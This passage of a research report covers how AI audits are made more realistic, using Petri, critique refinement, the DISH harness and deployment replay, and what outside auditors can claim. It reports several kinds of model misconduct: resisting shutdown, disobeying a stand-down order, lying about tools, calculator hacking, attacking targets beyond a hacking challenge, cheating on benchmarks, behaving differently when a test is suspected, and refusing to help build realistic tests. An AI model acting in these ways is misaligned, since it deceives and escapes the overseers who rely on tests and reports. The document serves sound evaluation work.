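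System prompts and tools helped considerably even without the code, and code with little connection to the scenario worked almost as well as closely matched code. With real materials, the judge's reasoning flagged sessions as "too clean" much less often, which may explain why they helped. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a large real program was harder for the auditor to keep track of than a small invented one.

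The same materials did little for a scenario about resisting shutdown, where rewriting the story helped more. The target worked through small coding problems until it received an alert that a newer model was about to replace it. It had administrator rights and could edit the shutdown script. Even with real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario around a detailed machine-learning project raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 32.8% because they came from a comparison set that included harmful and unusual chats.

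### Filtering what the auditor does

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter. Before each message or tool result reaches the target, another model checks it and sends anything implausible back to the auditor to rewrite. The filter should catch odd user behaviour, contradictory tool results and obviously planted temptations, but leave in the unusual authority or conflicting goals that many scenarios need. The boundary between the two is not always clear, and an overly strict filter would turn a test into an ordinary conversation.

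Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenario instructions by hand. It added specific names and places, removed statements that nobody was watching, and moved the opportunities for misconduct to later, less conspicuous points. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced verbalised awareness by a median of 37.2%, the rewriting alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% drop would take a model from mentioning a test in 20% of audits to about 10.5%. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall somewhat too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

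Chats are harder to improve than coding sessions, because most of what the target sees is the user's side of the conversation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion post to Kissane and colleagues' work, describes an attempt to make chats more realistic in tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The auditor could request messages from a pretrained checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B, which was given many real users' messages as examples. The win rate rose from 23% to 47%, almost the level expected from guessing, when only the first message was judged, but it did not improve when the whole conversation was judged.

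The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but it still cited the harmful subject and the neat way the story unfolded as signs of a test. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it also often cited a harmful subject, but rarely a neat story. Auditors should therefore work on the plot first. A staged customer who reveals one alarming fact per message, each slightly worse than the last, looks artificial even if each message reads naturally.

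### Having the target's model edit the audit

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the target's own model to find these flaws. Their method, critique refinement, improves every action the auditor takes before the target sees it:

1. The auditor model drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
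2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation and the draft, and explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. A copy of the target model compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
5. The process repeats from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In the main experiments, the auditor did this for four drafts in parallel, with two rounds each. A knockout between the four winners then decided which draft went to the target. Each turn therefore took 32 model calls instead of the usual two: 12 drafts, 8 critiques, 11 comparisons and one reply from the target.

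For the furniture shop, a first draft of the customer's message might read: "Hello, I am requesting a refund for order 48213, an oak table delivered on 12 November with a cracked leg." One criticism might be that few customers give every detail at once. The rewritten message could be "table came with a broken leg, can i get my money back".

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 of Petri's standard scenarios on four models. They used the target model as the judge and compared the audits with 40 real transcripts, half chats and half Claude Code sessions.

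| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Cost per audit, ordinary Petri | Cost per audit, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The gains are real, but most audits remain easy to spot. Opus 4.8 still picked out the staged transcript in 93% of pairs. Verbalised awareness fell in all four models, though the drop is uncertain for GPT-5.5 because it had so little to begin with.

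The method costs 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary audit. Running all 149 scenarios on Opus 4.8 would cost about $5,000 instead of about $215. The researchers paid more because their code made poor use of discounts for repeated text, and the table corrects for this. They suggest refining only the most important turns, but did not test the idea.

Adding rounds of critique helped much more than adding parallel drafts. With one draft and 16 rounds, the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 34%, while extra drafts without critiques barely changed it. A critique can point out a specific flaw for the auditor to remove, which a new draft may repeat.

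Auditors may not need to make scenarios more realistic when they test smaller models. In a related experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked ordinary Petri audits as more realistic than real transcripts in 66% of pairs, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. If the furniture shop's agent runs on a small model, its auditor might do better to spend money on more conversations than on realism.

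### Drift and the target's influence

An audit can easily look like real use if it no longer tests anything, so Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how well each audit carried out its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on GPT-5.5 and fell less on the other three models. The gains in realism remained in scenarios where the audit had stayed close to its instructions, so drift from the instructions does not explain them.

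To find the cause of GPT-5.5's larger drop, the researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on the ten scenarios with the worst drift. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific purpose of the test in about 9% of its critiques, against 49% for Opus 4.8, so it often advised the auditor to remove what the test needed. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give feedback on high-stakes actions. This helped keep the audits focused on what they were meant to test but probably limited the gain in realism.

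Critique refinement also lets the target's model influence its own audit. A model trying to pass could steer the auditor towards harmless scenarios, or leave a clue in the text that another copy would recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this and expect they could detect it in current models, but they did not investigate it. An auditor could reduce the risk by using critiques from another company's model, which the experiment with GPT-5.5 shows is possible. The drawback is that different models detect different flaws.

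Models may also refuse to help auditors make tests look real. When a researcher at the AI Security Institute used Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would mistake tests for real use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first declined because it was concerned about tricking models. It agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. The preview version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

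### Running the target in its real harness

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real materials for imitating a harness, while DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) runs the real harness. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains how DISH works for three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that took over Petri's development from Anthropic, built DISH with the AI Security Institute.

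The harness starts inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and supplies its own system prompt and tool definitions. DISH intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model. When the model issues a command, the auditor usually invents the result, while planning tools run normally. The auditor can also rewrite the notes the harness inserts into the conversation about the surroundings. Meridian Labs' *Dish* adds that testers can load a real code repository into the sandbox, so file reads return real content.

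Ahlqvist and colleagues tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each.

| Target | Harness | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, DISH | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 9% | 21% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 1% | 2% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 2% | 3% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 0.1% | 3% | Yes |
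| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 1% | 3% | No |

DISH reduced verbalised awareness only when combined with critique refinement. This combination had the highest win rate on every model, though it reached only 9% on GPT-5.5. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the harness's text from the transcripts before judging them. The gain had apparently come from the judge recognising the genuine system prompt and tools, rather than from any improvement in the rest of the audit.

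These scenarios involved high stakes, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another machine, so some of the remaining suspicion came from the task itself. To exclude that suspicion, Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated Souly and colleagues' experiment with newer models. They started each audit from the first message of a real Claude Code session and compared the result with that session. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%, so the judge was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the best model in the earlier study. The two studies used different harness set-ups and transcripts, but the earlier near-chance result doesn't extend to every newer model.

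In the same experiment, the ranking of the two methods on Opus 4.7 depended on how the judge compared them. DISH did slightly worse than ordinary Petri when the judge compared each with real sessions (13.6% against 15.8%), but the judge picked DISH 59.2% of the time when it compared the two directly. Realism is apparently not a single scale, so an auditor choosing between two methods should compare each with real conversations from the product.

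Every model ran only in its own developer's harness, so the results don't show what would happen in a third-party product. A developer may train a model inside its own harness, where the model learns what the system prompt and tools normally look like. In an unfamiliar harness, the model might have less to compare them with, or it might treat the whole set-up as unusual. Testing one model in several companies' harnesses would show which of these happens.

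### Does greater realism change what the model does?

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a more convincing audit should uncover more misconduct. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests after they supplied real materials. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered slightly more often, but the margins of error were wide. Suspicion may have had little effect on the behaviour. But the judge still recognised about two thirds of the improved audits, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

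Critique refinement raised judges' scores for concerning behaviour on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered them on GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why and concluded that the audits had changed in much the same way for every model, becoming longer and more gradual, with less obvious harm and less pressure to act.

In one scenario, the target was the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt was explicit about this, the first customer asked for MDMA, and every model refused. In the refined audit, the system prompt read like typical shop software and the customer asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched for them and returned a ranked table, then stopped one message later and admitted it should have refused at the start. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

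GPT-5.5's score fell for a different reason. In another scenario, it monitored emissions at a power station and could raise an alert that could notify the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it found falsified figures, and managers ordered it to stand down just before another false report was due. It disobeyed and sent a second alert. In the refined audit, it received no such order and could reach a manager, so it raised one authorised alert and left the decision to management.

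In both cases the request or situation had changed along with the realism. The higher scores on the Claude models could mean that they had been holding back when they suspected a test, or that they find disguised harm harder to refuse. The examples fit the second explanation better. To isolate the effect of suspicion, the researchers would have needed to keep the request and the pressure the same and make only the surroundings more realistic.

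Realistic audits can also miss misconduct because the target never notices the opportunity. Anthropic saw fewer unrequested actions from several models after its Petri 2.0 changes. When it read the transcripts, the temptations appeared to have become so inconspicuous that some models overlooked or ignored them. A low rate of misconduct in such an audit may be weak evidence of how the model would act if it noticed the opportunity.

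Google DeepMind researchers reported a larger drop in *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), which describes a Petri-style system for auditing Gemini agents. According to a summary by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. If the agents had been hiding a tendency to sabotage whenever they suspected a test, greater realism should have increased the rate. The drop instead suggests that unrealistic audits can create misconduct, either because the agents play along with an obvious fiction or because the auditor pushes them into it. Since both the realism and the nudges changed, the drop doesn't show which mattered more.

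The best use of a limited budget depends on what the auditor wants to know. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave an ordinary Petri auditor roughly the same budget as critique refinement, which was enough for 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audit but looked less realistic. Even the most realistic branch reached a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for critique refinement on the same comparison. An auditor looking for any possible failure needs more attempts, while one estimating how the agent behaves with customers needs realism.

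### Staging a scenario on a live product

The furniture shop's live agent already has the realism that DISH is meant to provide, because its system prompt, tools and order database are all real. An auditor who tests it still has to supply a plausible customer, with an account, a history and a reason to write.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the agent will refund an order to someone who didn't place it. With the shop's permission, a colleague buys a £60 lamp from her own account. The refund would be below the £200 limit, so the test covers what the agent does on its own. Two weeks later the auditor writes from a different account, gives the colleague's order number and asks for the money. The order is real and belongs to someone else, but no actual customer can lose anything.

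The agent may see more than the message, and each piece of information can give the test away.

| What the agent may see | What could look staged | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Created an hour ago, with a name like "Test User" | Open it weeks earlier with ordinary details |
| Purchase history | Nothing except the item under dispute | Buy one or two cheap things first |
| The disputed order | Never shipped, or marked as a sample | Let the shop deliver it normally |
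| Earlier conversations | Five refund requests in one day | Use each account for one attempt |
| The message | Every fact in perfect order | Leave out details until the agent asks |

The auditor can't see which of these fields the harness passes to the model. To find out in part, the auditor can use a spare account to ask the agent, as a customer might, what information the shop holds about that account. The agent may not reveal everything, but its reply could expose an odd label or missing data before the real test begins.

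Placing real orders limits the size of the test. By the same calculation as before, 100 conversations without a failure only put the failure rate below about 3%. They require 100 lamps, which cost £6,000 before returns, and 100 accounts with some history. Adding backdated customers to the shop's live database would be much cheaper. But a hundred accounts created at the same second, all with complete phone numbers, would look as artificial as order 12345, so the shop should copy the gaps and irregularities of its real records.

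A language model could write the customer's side of the conversation, but it would probably be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Both groups dealt with the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative and gave all their details early. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly, while people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with the simulators.

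The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the agent suspected a test, and their participants were paid volunteers playing a role. Still, the differences between simulated and human users suggest what to change in a script. The staged customer could open with "lamp arrived smashed, want a refund", look up the order number only when the agent asks for it, and get annoyed if the agent asks twice.

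Auditors can also adapt critique refinement by applying it only to the opening message. If they know the agent's base model, they could show it two drafts and ask which looks more like a real customer wrote it. They have to do this before sending anything, because they can't rewind a conversation with a live product.

The fraud itself should remain visible. Real fraudsters also give the wrong postcode or can't describe what they bought, and the agent may suspect a test then too. It should suspect a test as often in the audit as in real fraud attempts, and an auditor who polishes the requests too much can make it suspect one less often. Suppose again that the agent pays 10% of fraudulent requests when it suspects nothing, and none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of real attempts but only 5% of the auditor's, the audit finds wrongful refunds in 9.5% of cases when the true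 rate is 8%. The auditor can check for this only by comparing staged requests with real fraud attempts, which the shop would have to provide.

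## Can replaying real usage replace staged scenarios?

An auditor who stages refund requests has to guess how real customers behave. Replay avoids much of that guesswork because it starts from real users' past conversations. It works fairly well for common failures, as long as someone has access to those conversations. Auditors still need staged scenarios for rare and serious failures.

Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has tested replay on its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of a third-party product.

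### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once it is in use:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
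5. Have a grader model check every reply for each kind on the list. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop reported a cracked table leg, the agent asked for a photo, and the customer angrily demanded a refund. Replay would cut the log after that demand and have the new model answer it, without sending the answer to the customer.

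The method simulates only one reply, so everything the agent said earlier comes from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about what a tool had returned.

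### Do models notice the replay?

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 replay its own ChatGPT conversations, then compared the results with real use and traditional evaluations. They used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to label each transcript as a test or real use and to search the reasoning for remarks about being tested.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
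| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The effect on an audit can be calculated with the earlier formula, gap = (d − f) × (u − s). Suppose the earlier agent, which pays 10% of fraudulent refund requests unless it suspects a test, suspects one as often as GPT-5.2 detects one when asked. With replay, the payment rate in the audit would differ from the rate in real use by less than 0.03 percentage points. With a traditional evaluation that the agent recognises 99% of the time, the difference would be about 9.4 points.

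The traditional evaluations were easy to recognise, though. The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". These evaluations did not include audits that use real system prompts or critique refinement, so the study doesn't show how much replay improves on the best staged scenarios. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one dataset, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 datasets in that group, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test.

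The close match between replay and real use is an average over all kinds of ChatGPT conversations, so it could hide a difference in the few where misbehaviour is likely. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had written itself. In an actual forecast, a new model continues another model's conversation, and replay does not remove the traces of the earlier model's style that Li and colleagues found.

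### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only disallowed content. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%).

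That difference overstates replay's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, because its prompts produced no failures in any of the models. Without those three cases, replay scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts scores seven out of ten.

To measure how far a forecast was from the actual rate, the researchers divided the larger of the two by the smaller:

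error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | Error |
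|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Mentioning a test in its reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a web search. Replay predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common. Replay was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its frequency. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later ran their automated search on replayed conversations and concluded that the search would have revealed the problem before release. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the evidence that replay can discover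 new problems comes from a single case.

The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before they looked at its real-use data. The first was that replay would forecast more accurately than assuming every rate would stay the same. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of the categories for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

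The test of the second hypothesis, that replay would beat Challenging Prompts, narrowly met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). But the researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and they found none.

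OpenAI registered some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, when it had improved its simulation but had not yet seen the real-use data. It has not been able to repeat the check for GPT-5.5. It made forecasts for that model by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison. Checking forecasts after release requires keeping the old method running alongside the new one.

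### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

forecast / actual = (forecast / own replay) × (own replay / actual)

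"Own replay" is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers in its own past conversations. The first part compares two replays that differ only in the conversations, so it measures the change in what users do. The second part compares replay with real use of the same model, so it measures flaws in the environment.

Suppose the forecast is 6 cases per 100,000, a replay of the product's own conversations gives 12, and the actual rate is 10. The difference in conversations contributes a factor of 0.5 (6/12) and the difference in environment a factor of 1.2 (12/10), so the forecast is 0.6 times the actual rate. The two errors partly cancel because the first lowers the forecast and the second raises it.

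The environment caused most of the large errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that replayed replies had gone through different software from live ones. They have since fixed this. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

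Using more recent conversations might reduce the other kind of error. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, though updates to ChatGPT's system prompt caused some of that weekly variation.

### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's next reply may depend on dozens of look-ups and commands, and the systems behind them have changed since the original conversation. If the furniture shop replayed last month's complaint against today's order database, the record might show that the customer had already received a refund. The new model also can't have access to the live payment system, because it might send real money.

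Williams and colleagues' solution is a tool simulator, a language model that invents the result of each tool call. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 replayed them, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The simulator had four resources:

- the original session, so that an identical command could return the identical result, including any temporary failure
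- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw the real and the simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, it wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. But the researchers had used AI agents to alternately refine the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds. A judge that was not part of that process might find flaws that this one missed.

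As a further check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions and misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use. OpenAI then used the method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of use by OpenAI's own staff found increases of similar size. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of Sol, so the prediction was not a pure forecast.

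According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of 54,218 replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The figure was 0.76% in the original sessions, which several models had produced. The rise may come partly from Astra being more suspicious in general and partly from flaws in the simulation. Measuring Astra's awareness in its own real sessions would help separate the two.

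OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. But Sol may miss clues that Astra detects. Still, OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in replay and real use.

Awareness matters here because OpenAI used the replay to compare the two models' safety. Astra received 34 flags for seriously unwanted actions, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. That is reassuring, but the exclusion covers only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. The monitor also judged misbehaviour partly from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing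 misbehaviour by Astra.

### Public chats as a substitute

Outside auditors can't access OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error across the three newer models was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

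Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied five OpenAI models and found that hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been chance. The effect depended on the behaviour, and the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a fact.

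Such forecasts can be rough. In Sheahan and Carroll's results, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the real rate were 10 cases per 100,000, a forecast in that range could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Forecasts were much worse for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put the raw errors for these at about 37 times those for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably inflate that number, since the average error across all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six, was only 3.6.

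The poor performance is not surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages and 3% are just a single greeting. Both studies checked their forecasts only against ChatGPT, so they provide no direct evidence of how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of a customer-service agent with access to orders and payments.

Public chats may still be good enough to compare base models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked a judge to find anything misaligned in the replies. Anthropic researchers had already scored 11 of those models with Petri's staged scenarios, and the two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which of two explanations is right. Replayed chats might pick up a general tendency that also shows in high-stakes scenarios,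 or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, rather than on the serious misconduct that its scenarios target.

### Using a product's own logs

The main study excluded business customers' conversations on ChatGPT Enterprise and all traffic through the API, the interface that outside software uses to call a model. Many third-party products reach the model through the API, so the forecasts do not cover them. The software company behind the furniture shop's agent has better material for its own product, including real complaints, the system prompt and the results of each look-up. It could use them before changing its base model:

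1. Replay recent conversations with the current model and compare the results with the logs. Any difference reveals flaws in the simulation.
2. Replay the same conversations with the new model.
3. Compare the two replays with each other, so that flaws affecting both partly cancel, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6.
4. After the change, grade real conversations in the same way.

Replay could have prevented the misleading result in the earlier example, where a shop switched models and a staged audit showed an improvement even though the real rate of wrongful refunds stayed at 9.5%. If the replayed fraud attempts had looked like real use to both models, replay would have measured a rate of about 9.5% for each.

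The shop's logs might not contain enough fraud attempts to measure this precisely. If they contain 100 and the new model wrongly pays ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. A company that supplies many shops could combine their logs if its contracts allow it.

The single-reply limit may also matter more in a conversation with a fraudster than in an ordinary chat. Suppose the old model asked for a postcode and the fraudster gave the wrong one. The new model sees that mistake before it replies, although it might never have asked for the postcode itself. If so, replay would make the new model look safer than it is. Letting a simulated customer continue the conversation would avoid this, but it would bring back the problems of staged users.

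Logs are useful even without replay. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from how users respond. An angry "that's not what I asked for" may point to a failure that nobody had thought to track. Replayed replies don't provide this evidence because no user responds to them.

Privacy limits what a company can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. People who opt out may use the product differently, and the forecasts would not reflect that. The shop's logs contain names, addresses and order histories, and replaying them on a new base model could send this information to a company the customers have never dealt with.

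Removing personal details can make a conversation look like a test. Early research on transcript sorting found that placeholder file names had this effect, and a message signed "[NAME]" might too. The software company could replace each name and address with a realistic invented one, using the same replacement in both the message and the order record.

### What replay misses

Replay can reveal a failure only if the sample contains a conversation that triggers it. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The sample would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

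Sampling risky conversations more heavily helps with some rare failures. Suppose one in 500 of the shop's conversations is a fraud attempt. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about four, so the company could pick out 1,000 fraud attempts from several shops' logs and replay those instead. If the agent wrongly pays 9.5% of them, and only fraud attempts can lead to this failure, the rate across all conversations is

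0.2% × 9.5% = 0.019%

or 19 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of correction for future versions of their method, but have not tested it.

Even a corrected sample contains only situations that have already occurred. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for changing customers' bank details, the existing logs contain no attempts to misuse it. People may also use more capable models in new ways that don't appear in old conversations.

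The results for GPT-6 Astra show that replay can miss behavior that staged tests reveal. None of Astra's 54,218 replayed Codex tasks produced a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The same system card describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

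Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. The staged result may therefore overstate what Astra would do on the real internet. But ordinary coding sessions rarely offer an opportunity for such attacks, so replaying more of them would do little to settle the question.

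## What can a third-party auditor credibly claim?

Staged tests and replayed logs cannot establish that the furniture shop's agent "does not refund orders to the wrong person." They can support several narrower claims, and test recognition affects each one differently. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators of AI developers start from the developers' stated safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This approach also suits product audits, because the auditor has to decide what evidence a claim needs before running any tests.

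| Claim about the shop's agent | What the auditor needs | Effect of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| It paid a wrongful refund in a test | One transcript and the payment record | Little, though it may leave the cause unclear |
| It paid none in these tests | Every transcript, checked carefully | None on the claim, but a large effect on what readers can infer from it |
| It pays them in under 1% of real fraud attempts | A large sample, and evidence that the agent acts alike in tests and real use | The true rate may be many times the measured one |
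| It is safer than a rival product | The same tests on both products, with awareness measured in both | The ranking may be the wrong way round |
| It cannot refund more than £200 without approval | Access to the control that holds the payment | Almost none, if the auditor tests the control directly |

### What happened in the tests

A single failure proves that an agent can fail in that way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. Those actions happened regardless of what the model believed. Nine in 43 is not a failure rate for products that run on Mythos 5, because the task was hacking and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Even for that exact test, the true rate could plausibly be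 anywhere from about 11% to 35%, because there were only 43 runs.

A company may argue that its agent misbehaved only because it detected that the customer was fake. The auditor doesn't have to settle this before reporting the failure. If a shop's agent sends £60 to the wrong account, the auditor can report the transfer as a fact and leave the explanation open.

A recorded success or failure can also come from a flaw in the test. Hamin and Edelman, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the center's old transcripts for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how it worked in practice. On one internal hacking benchmark, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs. Some, for example, crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman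 recommend reviewing transcripts, with AI tools to help with the volume.

For the shop's auditor, a missed failure is the bigger danger. A grader that looks for the words "refund approved" will miss an agent that gives a fraudster store credit. The claim "The agent paid no wrongful refunds in 1,000 tests" is therefore only as reliable as the grader. It remains true even if the agent recognised every test, but a reader will take it as a prediction about real customers unless the auditor explains why it isn't one.

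### How far a clean result reaches

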